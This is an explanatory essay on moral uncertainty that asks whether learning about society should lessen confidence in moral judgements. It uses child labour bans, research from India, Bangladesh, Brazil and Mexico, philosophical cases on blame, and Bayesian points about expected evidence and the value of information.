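# Moral uncertainty and whether learning more about society should make us less sure of right and wrong

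## What does it mean to be unsure whether something is good or bad?

Moral uncertainty is doubt about which basic moral principles are right, or how much weight each deserves, even once the facts of a case are clear. It belongs to a wider subject in moral philosophy, how people should judge and act when they don't know everything relevant. Seventeenth-century Catholic theologians argued over how sure a person must be that an act is permissible before doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recounts that the Jansenists told people to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. The Jesuits were more lenient, and allowed an act if, for instance, the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century and have worked on it steadily since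 Ted Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in 2000.

As people learn how a society works, including who bears the burden of a policy or what depends on a custom, they often find it harder to call the policy or custom good or bad. This raises the questions of whether such learning is a good reason to be less confident, how to describe moral doubt precisely enough to reason with it, and whether admitting doubt means giving up the idea that there is one true morality. The answers depend on what the doubt is about, which can vary a great deal even within a single question, such as whether a poor country should ban child labour.

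Child labour affects 6.2 million children in Uganda, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), and the government renewed its call to end it in October 2026. The labour ministry's acting permanent secretary, Alex Asiimwe, argued that child labour denies children education and health care and keeps families poor. Someone who hears this might favour a ban, spend a month reading about poor households, and then say "I no longer know." She could mean any of five things.

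### Principles, verdicts and credences

A principle is a general moral claim, such as "It is bad for children to have to work for a living." A verdict is a moral judgement about a particular act, policy, custom or person, such as "This country ought to ban child labour." Someone can be almost certain of the principle and have no idea whether the country ought to ban child labour.

Philosophers measure this uncertainty with credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) sometimes assign credences to whole moral theories, though they say their argument doesn't depend on the exact values. Suppose the reader of reports thinks a ban is right if and only if three things hold: work harms children, a ban would reduce the work, and the reduction would be worth the families' lost income. Her credences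 in these are 0.99, 0.7 and 0.7. If the three are independent, her credence that all of them hold is 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.49. She is therefore almost evenly divided on whether the ban is right, while remaining nearly certain that work harms children.

Most people are more certain that beating a child for working slowly is wrong than they are of any general theory that would explain why.

### Five ways of not knowing

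She may simply not know what the ban would do. Children might leave the workshops for school, or they might leave for worse-paid work that no inspector visits. Adult wages might rise once employers can no longer hire children, or the workshops might close. This is factual uncertainty, which means not knowing the non-moral facts that a moral judgment depends on. Two people who share every moral principle can still disagree about a ban because they expect it to have different effects. The remedy is more evidence, and economists have gathered some.

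Suppose she somehow learned every effect of the ban and still could not tell whether it was good or bad. Her uncertainty would then be moral. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who has £20 to spend. It would buy her a pleasant restaurant meal, or four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money can do, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she cannot tell whether she has to give it away or is free to spend it on dinner. They also describe a government considering a carbon tax. It knows that the tax would leave living people poorer and future people better off, but it does not know how to weigh one group against the other. A child labour ban could easily raise the same problem, with parents losing income this year and their children gaining from school twenty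 years later.

MacAskill and colleagues think moral uncertainty is the normal condition, because ethics is hard and people disagree widely about it. In *Uncertain Facts or Uncertain Values?*, Theisen and Germar (2024) tested whether people outside philosophy experience it as separate from ignorance of the facts, and found that they do, though the distinction is a bit blurred. They asked 265 participants to describe a moral case of their own about which they were unsure, and then to rate a series of statements about the doubt. The ratings fell into three groups: a lack of information, unclear consequences, and normative uncertainty, which concerns the moral questions themselves. A further 402 people read invented scenarios in which the researchers varied how certain the facts were and how sharply values clashed. Less certain facts mostly raised the factual scores, and sharper clashes of values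 mostly raised the normative ones. Each change also had a smaller effect on the other score, as Theisen (2024) acknowledges in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, apparently because both scales also pick up how unsure a person feels overall.

Theisen also concludes from this work that ordinary people's moral doubt mainly involves conflicts between values, and less often involves wondering which of two general claims is true. But a value conflict is different from a doubt. In a value conflict, real goods compete, so every option loses something. The philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, imagined having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then finding that he could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. His two duties conflicted, but he was certain that he would be justified in breaking the promise.

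Michael Stocker and others have argued that a person who chose the better option can still rationally regret what she gave up, because the gain does not make up for that particular loss. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* presents this argument as one of the considerations in favour of *value pluralism*, the view that there are several basic kinds of value. On such a view, the reader of reports may be sure that the country should pass the ban and also think that a widow who loses her son's wages has a just complaint against it. She hesitates only over the word "good". She also doesn't have to accept every claim as a moral one. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, distinguishes pluralism from relativism on the ground that pluralists hold that there are rational limits on what can count as a moral value. A factory owner's liking for cheap and obedient workers does not become a moral value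 because he feels it strongly.

There may also be no fact about which option is better, which philosophers call indeterminacy. It is easy to confuse with ignorance, and J. Robert G. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, distinguishes the two with a pair of cases. In both, you told Mary that you would vote for her as party president, and you have since learned that Fred's policies are much better. In the first case, you cannot remember whether what you said was a promise, so there is a fact about whether you promised, but you have forgotten it. In the second, you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. You know all the underlying facts, and they do not settle whether you promised.

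Child labour has plenty of cases like the second. Someone could know exactly how long a thirteen-year-old spends herding the family's goats before school, and what she is paid, and still find no answer to whether she counts as a child labourer. Ten minutes of chores a day are clearly permissible and fourteen hours in a mine are clearly not, yet it is hard to believe that any single extra minute makes the difference. Williams cites a similar series about how much blood one may take from a person. Philosophers usually hold that some acts are borderline cases of permissibility, and Gamester's *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness* takes this view as a starting point. Legislators can write an age and a number of hours into the law, but since there was no boundary for them to discover, they are making a decision about the borderline cases.

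It may also be indeterminate how to weigh different goods against each other. In another of Williams's examples, you can give a bag of things to a shop that raises money for homeless people or to one that supports the arts. You know how much good each gift would do in its own terms. Williams, following John Broome, thinks there is no fact about how much extra artistic activity among poor children is worth one night of someone sleeping rough. If that is right, there may also be no exact rate at which a year of school makes up for a season of short meals. Ruth Chang instead argues that two options can be on a par, a definite relation distinct from one being better or the two being equal. Even where the underlying matter is indeterminate, what one ought to do might not be. Williams points out that a moral theory could include a rule that a borderline promise automatically gives way.

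Finally, she may think the question is incomplete until someone adds "by whose standards?" That is moral relativism, the view that there is no single true or most justified morality and that moral claims hold only relative to some standpoint. A relativist can still be unsure about what her culture accepts, if moral truth depends on culture, or about what she herself values, if it depends on the individual. Theisen ran two studies of how ordinary people understand their own moral doubt. In the first, most described it as ambivalence. In the second, which reworded the task, people chose a relativist reading in more than two thirds of cases. The answers differed too much between the two versions for the exact share to mean much, but few people in either study took their doubt to concern an objective moral fact. These results don't bear on whether relativism is true. Someone who doubts what a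 ban would do, or which principle should decide the matter, can reject relativism.

### Acting without knowing

A person who does not know how things will turn out may still know what to do. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Frank Jackson, 1991) gives the standard example. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint, and she has three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

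Jill should obviously give John drug A, yet she knows that one of the other two drugs would do him more good. Here "ought" can be relative to all the facts, in which case Jill ought to give whichever drug cures John, or relative to her evidence, in which case she ought to give A.

The usual way to choose based on the evidence is to compute each option's expected value, which economists and decision theorists often call expected utility. This is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Jill's case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a value of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to a partial cure and −100 to John's death. Drugs B and C are equally likely to be the complete cure, and drug A brings a partial cure whichever one it is.

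| Drug | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 | 90 |
| B | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) | 0 |
| C | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 100 | 0 |

On these figures, Jill would have to be more than 95% sure that B was the cure before it became the better choice. The case also shows that one should not always do whatever is most likely to be best. Drug A has no chance of being the best option and B has an even chance, so Jill would choose B and risk John's life if she followed that rule.

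Some philosophers, including G. E. Moore, have held that what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, known or not. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, thinks that Jill's case refutes them. On their view, Jill knows that giving drug A is not what she ought to do. If she is rational and acts on this knowledge, she will refuse to give A and will risk killing a man to clear up his skin. Defenders of the view reply that Jill would deserve blame for gambling, whatever she ought to do. Kiesewetter answers that this does not explain how she could reason her way to giving drug A.

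Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, objects that distinguishing two senses of "ought" is not enough, because Jill has to either give A or not give it, and she needs one answer to finish deliberating. Kiesewetter admits that tying that answer to her evidence also has a problem. If a colleague who knows that C is the cure walks in, the colleague will naturally tell Jill that she ought to give C, and it would be odd to call that false because Jill had no evidence for it a minute earlier.

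The evidence-relative sense is the useful one for understanding how learning affects moral judgement. Once Jill hears from the colleague, she should switch from A to C, even though her values haven't changed and her earlier preference for A was not a mistake. A verdict on child labour can change in the same way when new studies come in. Kiesewetter also argues for relying on the evidence available to a person rather than on her beliefs, because otherwise people could escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. For example, a minister does not escape her obligations on child labour by leaving the reports unread.

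A government may also have an option like drug A. If it cannot tell whether a total ban on child labour would rescue the poorest families' children or ruin the families, it might pay parents to keep their children in school. Nobody expects this to end child labour, but it seems unlikely to do terrible harm. Ministers could be quite sure of that choice and have no idea what a ban would have done. Jill could treat B and C as equally likely to be the cure, and she knew that a death is worse than a rash. Ministers who cannot say how much schooling would make up for a hungry winter, by contrast, cannot make the same kind of calculation, even with better forecasts of what the ban would do.

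## How does learning about society make policies and people harder to judge?

As a student in Bangladesh, Sohel welcomed an American bill against child labour because he was glad someone was fighting for children's rights. He began to see the bill differently when he became the production manager of a clothing factory and had to turn away children who needed jobs. If a child's situation was especially bad, he sometimes took the risk and let the child work. The photojournalist Shahidul Alam tells his story in *Thank You Mr. Harkin, Sir!*

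Sohel had learned what the bill did and got to know the people it affected. Someone may change her view of a policy when she discovers results she didn't expect, or her view of a person when she finds out how he came to act as he did. Both discoveries make judging harder, but the first is mostly about cause and effect, and the second is mostly about blame.

### Why plans have results nobody intended

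In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons why deliberate action often has unforeseen results. People lack knowledge, and getting more before they act may take too much time or effort. They make errors, such as assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider later ones. They may also follow a basic value that requires them to act in a certain way whatever the consequences. Merton's example was Protestants who worked hard and lived sparely as a religious duty, and so accumulated wealth that undermined their austere way of life. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it is about. Merton thought that Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent that misery.

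More information helps with only some of these. A campaigner who knows nothing about poor families' incomes can read about them. Another may believe that employing children is wrong, whatever the consequences of banning it. If she hears that a ban failed, she may change her mind about the law but still believe child labour is wrong. Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen results are bad.

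Statistics can't fully remove the ignorance that Merton put first, for a reason Hayek (1945) made famous in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. An economy runs largely on knowledge of "particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is standing idle. Millions of people each have a little of this knowledge. Statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Hayek argued that prices coordinate people better than central economic planning does. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

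A law can affect people in the same way. None of the child workers whom Alam interviewed had heard of Tom Harkin, the US senator behind the bill, though many of them had lost their jobs because of it. Hayek wanted to leave decisions that depend on local knowledge to the "man on the spot". This is a weakness in the case of child labour, because the man on the spot may be an employer who profits from it. Children in Alam's report worked for 500 taka a month when the legal minimum for a factory helper was 930. Hayek's argument is also a problem for a law's opponents, because they too have to predict what millions of families will do.

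### How a ban could increase child labour

Kaushik Basu and Pham Hoang Van published the standard economic model of child labour in 1998. They assumed that parents would rather not send their children to work and do so only when the adults' wages can't cover the family's subsistence, and that children can do the same jobs as adults but get less done in a day. In 2005 Basu used the model to work out what happens when a government bans child labour but catches few of the employers who break the law. Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li tested the idea on India in *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* (2020).

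Suppose a child earns 10 a day before the ban. The ban brings a fine of 200, and an employer has a 1% chance of paying it for each day that he employs the child. His expected fine is 200 × 0.01, or 2 a day. He could hire an adult instead, so he will keep the child only if the child's wage falls to 8. If the family needs 20 from its children to reach subsistence, it now has to send them out for longer:

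- before the ban, 20 ÷ 10 = 2 days of work
- after the ban, 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 days of work

In a 2013 draft of their study, Bharadwaj and colleagues give the general formula, which counts working children instead of days:

children's work = (s − w) ÷ (γw − pD)

Here s is the cost of subsistence and w is the adult wage, so the children have to fill the gap s − w. A child produces a fraction γ of what an adult does and earns γw without a ban. The expected fine pD is the probability of getting caught times the size of the fine. As pD rises, the family needs more work from its children, until it has no more children to send. The extra workers then push down wages, including those of adults. If the parents in the example earn 4 less as a result, the children have to earn 24, which takes three days even if their own wage stays at 8.

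The same model can also give the opposite result. If the government enforces the ban perfectly, employers have to hire adults, and adult wages may rise so far that no family needs its children's earnings. A ban in only one industry might not change the total amount of child labour. If workers can switch trades easily, children move from the factories to the farms and adults move the other way. Nobody can therefore use the theory to decide whether to support a ban without knowing how poor the families are, how often inspectors visit and how easily people can change jobs.

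### What happened in India and Bangladesh

India's Child Labour (Prohibition and Regulation) Act of 1986 barred children under 14 from a list of trades that included mining, making matches and rolling cigarettes. It exempted most farm work and all family businesses. Enforcement was weak. From 1990 to 1993, state inspectors made 60,717 visits, which led to 772 convictions. A newspaper reported in 1994 that a forged certificate of age cost 100 rupees.

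Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a national survey from 1983 with surveys from 1987–88 and 1993–94. In a 2015 draft, they describe a simple comparison between children under 14 and those aged 14 to 17. After the Act, the younger group's probability of working rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the older group's. Child labour was falling in India throughout the period, so this means that it fell more slowly among the children the Act was supposed to protect, not that more of them were working. Older teenagers may also have been leaving work for reasons unrelated to the law. When the economists compared only 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

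The economists put more trust in comparing children of the same age who did and did not have a sibling aged 10 to 13, old enough to be earning and young enough for the ban to apply. If the Act cuts a 12-year-old's wage, her family loses income and may send her brother to work as well. Among children aged 10 to 13, having such a sibling raised the probability of working after the ban by 0.9 percentage points, or about 8% of the earlier rate. Among children aged 6 to 9, the increase was 0.4 points, or about 25% of the earlier rate. The increases were larger in poor families and in states with more inspections, and children's wages fell relative to adults', all of which fits Basu's account.

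In both drafts, the economists judged affected households to be "unambiguously worse off", but in the version published in a journal in 2020 they reported no economically meaningful change in household assets or calorie intake, and less schooling only among the younger children. The evidence suggests that the Act pushed a small number of extra children into work, roughly nine in every thousand of those aged 10 to 13 with a sibling of the relevant age, without making their families noticeably poorer. That is a good reason to oppose a weakly enforced ban where many families live near subsistence, but it doesn't justify leaving child labour alone. In a summary for VoxEU, the economists recommended cash payments to families and more investment in education.

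The Bangladeshi case is more dramatic, but its numbers are less reliable. In 1992 Harkin first introduced his bill to keep goods made by children out of the United States. It never became law, but the United States bought most of Bangladesh's garments, and when Harkin reintroduced the bill in 1993 the factories began dismissing children. People usually say that 50,000 children lost their jobs, a figure Alam traces to a press release that the garment employers issued in October 1994. The employers had a motive to make the bill look harmful, but also to hide how many children they had been employing. A UNICEF worker confirmed to Alam that the jobs "went overnight", but not how many there were. Officials later registered 10,547 child workers, of whom 8,067 enrolled in special schools. We can't use these counts to check the figure of 50,000, because the officials missed many children who had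 already lost their jobs and others whose employers denied having hired them. It is best to treat 50,000 as the employers' estimate.

We also know only part of what happened to the children. Staff from UNICEF and the International Labour Organization (ILO) looked for them and found some of them crushing stones or hustling on the streets, which was more dangerous than sewing shirts. Alam does not say how many they found. In 1995 the two organisations and the garment employers agreed that factories would hire no more children under 14, and that existing child workers would get a school place and 300 taka a month. According to New Tactics' *Phasing Out Child Labor in the Garment Industry*, monitors found child workers in about 42.5% of factories in their first survey in 1995 and in 4.5% by 2000. The agreement evidently got children out of the factories, but these figures don't measure whether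 they were better off elsewhere. A senior ILO official doubted that they were, and told Alam that the millions of dollars spent on 8,000 children could have transformed their lives if the children had received the money instead.

The sudden dismissals look like a disaster for many of the children. A gradual withdrawal with schooling and a stipend is a different policy, and we can learn little from the dismissals about whether it was a good one.

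### Bans that reduced child labour

In December 1998, Brazil raised its minimum working age from 14 to 16. Children who already had jobs could keep them, so the change mostly affected those who turned 14 after the law passed. *The Short- And Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban* (Piza, Souza and colleagues, 2022) compared otherwise similar children whose birthdays fell on either side of the cut-off. It found no effect on Brazilian children as a whole, but among boys in towns and cities, paid work fell by 35% and the share who only attended school rose by 10%. Brazil had not yet introduced its national programme of cash payments to poor families, so those payments can't explain the result.

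A large effect in one group and none overall calls for some caution, because researchers who check enough groups will eventually find an effect in one by chance. But Piza and colleagues had reasons to expect this pattern. Most 14-year-olds who worked in the countryside were unpaid, and more than half of the girls with paid jobs in towns were domestic workers in private homes, where inspectors seldom go.

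The lasting benefits are harder to find. At 18 the boys were still almost 20% less likely to have a paid job, but between eight and fifteen years after the ban they had no more education than slightly older boys, were no more likely to be employed, and earned no more. Someone who values school only for what it leads to may conclude that the ban achieved little, while someone who thinks that children should be free from paid work for its own sake can call it a success. Even if they agreed on all the data, they could still disagree about the ban because the remaining doubt is moral.

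In 2015, Mexico raised its minimum working age from 14 to 15 and increased the penalties for employers. In *Child Labor Bans, Employment, and School Attendance*, Kozhaya and Martínez Flores (2025) used children's dates of birth to study the change and found that the ban cut the probability of working by 1.2 percentage points, or 16%. School enrolment also rose, and Piza and colleagues note that both effects persisted for several years.

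The reader of reports was almost evenly divided on a ban, partly because her credence that it would reduce child labour was only 0.7. After reading these studies, she should ask which ban she has in mind. For a country with desperately poor families and few inspectors, she might lower the 0.7 to 0.3 and keep her other credences the same. Her credence that the ban is right would then fall to about 0.21. For a ban like Mexico's, she might raise the 0.7 to 0.9, and her credence that the ban is right would rise to about 0.62. The numbers are only illustrative, but she can now say more about each country than she could about bans in general.

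### How far can anyone trust the evidence?

The Brazilian research also shows how much a result can depend on an analyst's choices. Bargain and Boutin (2019), in *Minimum Age Regulation and Child Labor*, concluded that the 1998 ban had no sizeable overall effect in the short run. Piza and Souza had earlier used the same 1999 household survey and found that the ban cut work among urban boys by about a third. Bargain and Boutin counted unpaid family work as well as paid jobs, combined boys with girls and towns with the countryside, and left out children who were not sons or daughters of the household head. None of these choices is absurd. The two teams partly agree, because Bargain and Boutin found a fall of four percentage points in states with more inspections than the median. In India, by contrast, child labour increased more where there were more inspections. Perhaps fewer Brazilian families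 were so poor that a lower wage forced them to send more children to work.

Nate Breznau and colleagues studied this kind of disagreement on a much larger scale in *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (2022). They gave 73 research teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from large negative effects to large positive ones. About a quarter were negative and statistically significant, about a sixth were positive and significant, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. All the decisions Breznau and colleagues could identify in the teams' work explained less than 5% of the variation in the results. In 2024, George Borjas and Breznau re-examined the experiment and found that teams who favoured immigration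 tended to report more positive effects than teams who opposed it.

Researchers' estimates can vary widely even for a single policy, where they have more to go on than when they compare a few dozen countries. Nick Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, asked 146 teams to estimate how a US immigration programme had affected employment. The middle half of the teams' first estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. The range was still 2.4 points after the organisers specified the research design and cleaned the data. The main Indian estimate is only 0.9 points, and the Mexican result is only slightly larger. One can't simply apply one study's margin of error to another, but effects this small from a single team deserve less confidence than their statistical tests alone would justify.

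Predicting social change is harder still. In *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative, a group of researchers, asked teams of social scientists to forecast monthly trends in the United States, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. The first round had 86 teams and the second had 120, both during the COVID-19 pandemic. On average, the scientists did no better than simple statistical rules, such as projecting the past average forward, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject or used simple models based on past data. The results are a reason to be wary of general expertise, although forecasting a national trend in a pandemic differs from forecasting the effect of a law. Someone who confidently predicts what a new ban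 will do, good or bad, should probably be less sure unless similar bans have been tried in similar places.

### Is "it will backfire" just an excuse?

The economist Albert Hirschman would have been suspicious of how easily people take up the Indian and Bangladeshi stories. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he showed that conservatives had used three stock arguments against the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state: that a reform would do the opposite of what its supporters wanted (the "perversity thesis"), that it would change nothing, or that it would endanger something valuable that earlier generations had won. Because people can make these arguments against any reform, hearing one is very little evidence that a particular reform will fail.

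Hirschman accepted that policies sometimes backfire, but he thought people claimed this much more often than it happened, and that unwelcome side effects usually cancel only part of a policy's benefit. For example, some drivers might take more risks once the law makes them wear seat belts, but probably not enough to increase road deaths. He also found that reformers had stock arguments of their own, such as the claim that disaster would follow if nobody acted.

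The evidence on child labour gives him considerable support. The perversity thesis fits India, where the estimated effect is real but small. It partly fits Bangladesh, where some dismissed children ended up in worse jobs but far fewer factories employed children five years later. It doesn't fit urban boys in Brazil or children in Mexico. In many places, the claim that the law changes nothing may be closest to the truth. In 2012, Eric Edmonds and Maheshwor Shrestha examined data from about 60 low-income countries. According to a summary by Bharadwaj and colleagues, they found no sign that the likelihood of working jumped at the legal minimum age.

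However, Hirschman's history can't settle whether a particular reform will fail. Bharadwaj and colleagues supported their claim that the Indian ban backfired by describing how this could happen, working out what else should then be true, and checking whether wages and siblings' work had changed accordingly. Readers should give that kind of evidence much more weight than a general feeling that reformers are naive, and they should ask for equally good evidence when someone tells them that a reform will succeed. Effects that nobody has measured, including those in the distant future, raise a further problem, which philosophers call cluelessness.

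### When the doubt is about a person

Alam also met Sabeena, a girl of 13 who worked in a garment factory seven days a week and began her studies at eleven at night, usually by candlelight. Someone who heard only this might condemn her parents without knowing that her father was in poor health and that free schooling had ended after Grade Five. Sabeena earned 2,200 taka a month and was the family's main breadwinner. The special schools would have given her 300 taka and taught her only up to Grade Five, which she had already finished.

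Her hours are still bad for her, but whether her parents acted wrongly is much less clear, since it is hard to say what else they should have done. If they had no better option, they were justified and there is nothing to excuse. In other cases, an act can be wrong while the person who did it deserves less blame, for instance because he was terrified or badly misinformed. People who say they "can't judge" someone may doubt that the act was wrong, or they may only doubt how much the person is to blame for it.

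Knowing more about a person's reasons can also increase blame. Farooq, the manager of Sabeena's factory, hires children of ten to twelve. He told Alam that they were the best workers because they were obedient and easier to control.

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson described what happens to blame when people start to see someone mainly as the product of causes. People ordinarily respond to one another with resentment, gratitude, indignation and forgiveness, which reflect how much they care about other people's intentions. They give up resentment if they learn that the other person was pushed or did not know what he was doing. They may also take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see the person as someone to manage, treat or train, as people often do with small children or someone with a severe mental illness. Strawson noted that people can see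 ordinary adults this way too, out of curiosity, as a matter of policy or to escape the strain of involvement, though he doubted that anyone could do it all the time.

A social scientist who studies crime takes something like the objective attitude as part of the job. This attitude is useful for finding out why burglary rises, and a reader who spends a month with such research may find that her indignation has faded. That doesn't show that burglary is permissible, because she has been studying what causes it rather than whether it is wrong.

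Gary Watson (1987) tested Strawson's account on a real murderer, Robert Harris, in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*. In 1978 Harris stole a car from two sixteen-year-old boys in San Diego, shot them both dead and ate the rest of their lunch. He laughed about it afterwards, and other prisoners on death row detested him. Watson then describes Harris's childhood. His father beat him savagely and his mother came to reject him. As a small boy he was sensitive and longed for affection. At fourteen he went to a youth prison, where other inmates raped him, and by the time he came out he enjoyed torturing animals.

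Most readers feel sorry for the boy, but Watson points out that they are still horrified by what the man did, and neither reaction seems to be a mistake. Readers may also suspect that they could have become just as vile in Harris's place, which makes it harder to feel superior to him. Watson also saw a difficulty here for Strawson. If blaming someone means making a moral demand of him, it seems to make sense only if he can understand the demand. A man who has completely rejected other people's claims may not be able to, so the strange result is that the most extreme evil could put a person beyond blame.

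After learning Harris's history, a reader may reasonably doubt how much blame he deserved and whether she is in any position to say. But the history gives no reason to be less certain that the murders were wrong, and her distress depends on that certainty. It also doesn't show that he had no choice, since most people whose parents beat them never kill anyone.

Many people nevertheless suspect that explaining a crime leads to condoning it. The psychologists Arthur Miller, Amy Gordon and Amy Buddie reviewed the evidence in *Accounting for Evil and Cruelty* (1999) and concluded that the suspicion has some basis. Explaining a wrongdoer's behaviour can soften a person's attitude towards him, particularly if the explanation refers to his situation and not to his character. Audiences also tend to assume that a researcher who gives a situational explanation is excusing the wrongdoer, even if she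 doesn't mean to. Michael Gill and Stephanie Cerce studied life stories like Harris's in *He Never Willed to Have the Will He Has* (2017). People blamed an offender less after hearing how his past had shaped him. They still thought that he had acted freely at the time, but they were less inclined to think that he had made himself the sort of person he was.

These experiments show how people react to explanations, but not whether they should react that way. The fact that Harris did not choose his upbringing is relevant to how much he is to blame. However, someone who learns this might also soften her judgment where that isn't justified, for instance by starting to think that the killing itself was less serious.

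People also sometimes excuse those who took part in practices such as slavery by saying that their culture made them unable to see the wrong. In *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams replies that this inability is rarely more than an assumption. She argues that much of what looks like ignorance is affected, meaning that people choose not to know what they could and should know. They avoid asking questions, use euphemisms, or refuse to consider that a practice they benefit from might be wrong. Learning about a culture may therefore show how its members avoided uncomfortable facts, and give observers more reason to blame them.

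Her argument is strongest when people could have learned the facts. It is weaker against someone who inquired honestly and still reached the wrong moral conclusion, and philosophers disagree about whether such a sincere false belief excuses a person. In practice, one can look for signs that people tried to avoid finding out. Saleha, an under-age factory worker, had to hide under a table, in a locked toilet or on the roof in the sun for two or three hours whenever foreign buyers visited. A buyer who saw no children on a single visit may have been honestly deceived. He would be much harder to excuse if he had heard about the hiding places and still never asked to see the roof.

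## Should a rational person expect to become less sure by learning more?

Suppose the reader of reports is considering a plan to pay poor families who keep their children in school. Her credence that the plan is good is 0.8, and she is about to read a study of it. She thinks the study has a 0.7 chance of being favourable if the plan is good, and a 0.2 chance if it isn't. Before reading it, she can work out how each result should change her confidence.

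The probability of a favourable result is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. The probability that the plan is good and the result is favourable is 0.56, so a favourable result should raise her credence to 0.56 ÷ 0.60, or 0.93. The probability of an unfavourable result is 0.40, and the probability that the plan is good and the result is unfavourable is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so an unfavourable result should lower her credence to 0.24 ÷ 0.40, or 0.60. Philosophers call this conditionalising, or updating by Bayes' rule.

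| Result | Probability | Credence afterwards | Probability × credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Unfavourable | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Average | | | 0.80 |

The study may well lower her confidence, but the average of the credences she might end up with is the one she has already. The same holds for any claim H and any list of possible findings E₁, E₂ and so on, provided that she will make exactly one of them:

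P(H) = P(H | E₁) × P(E₁) + P(H | E₂) × P(E₂) + …

Each product is the probability that H is true and that she makes that finding, so the products add up to the probability of H. People often call this result conservation of expected evidence. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, point out that if merely thinking about the possible results makes someone want to change her credence, she must have set it wrongly. If she already expects the study to make her less sure on average, she should be less sure now.

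She can still think she will *probably* become less sure. Suppose her credence that the plan is good is 0.8, and that if it is good, there is a one in four chance that an archive contains proof of it. She has a 0.2 chance of finding the proof, which would raise her credence to 1, and a 0.8 chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 0.75. As LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, a likely small change in one direction has to balance an unlikely large change in the other.

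She can't expect to move closer to 0.5 on average either. Her credence is now 0.30 away from 0.5. A favourable result would put it 0.43 away and an unfavourable one 0.10 away, so the average distance would still be 0.60 × 0.43 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.30. Suppose the study were more reliable, so that a favourable result had a 0.9 chance when the plan was good and a 0.1 chance when it wasn't. Her credence would then end up at 0.97 or, if the result was unfavourable, at 0.31, which would make her fairly confident that the plan was bad. Her average distance from 0.5 would rise to 0.40. In general, the average distance stays the same unless some possible result would carry her past 0.5, in which case it grows.

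Other people can coherently expect the reader to become less sure. *Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in American Economic Review: Insights, shows that under certain conditions, one person should expect better information to bring another person's estimate closer to their own. Suppose a lecturer's credence in the plan is 0.5. He gives a favourable result a probability of 0.45, so he expects the reader's credence to average 0.45 × 0.93 + 0.55 × 0.60, or 0.75. He can therefore expect the study to make her less confident, although she should not expect this herself. People who say that education makes students less sure of their politics may have this kind of expectation. Its reliability depends on whether the lecturer's credence is better founded than the students'.

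### Why information is worth having even if it shakes your confidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free information before making a decision can't lower the expected value of the choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that Hosiasson anticipated the argument in a 1931 paper and that Frank Ramsey made it in an unpublished note.

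Suppose enacting a good plan is worth +1, enacting a bad one is worth −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the reader has to decide without the study, enacting the plan has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.40, so she enacts it. If she reads the study first, her choice depends on the result:

- after a favourable result, enacting is worth 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × (−2), or about 0.80, so she enacts the plan
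- after an unfavourable result, enacting is worth 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × (−2) = −0.20, so she does nothing and gets 0

Her expected value before reading is therefore 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.48. The whole gain of 0.08 comes from the possibility that the study will make her less confident, because after a favourable result she would do what she was going to do anyway. If a bad plan meant a loss of just 1, she would enact the plan whatever the study found, so reading it would neither raise nor lower her expected value.

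In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) sets out the theorem's conditions. Gathering the information must not itself leave the person worse off. Whatever she learns must be true, and her possible findings must form a partition, so exactly one of them is true in any possible situation. She must also have coherent credences, conditionalise on what she learns, and choose the option with the highest expected utility.

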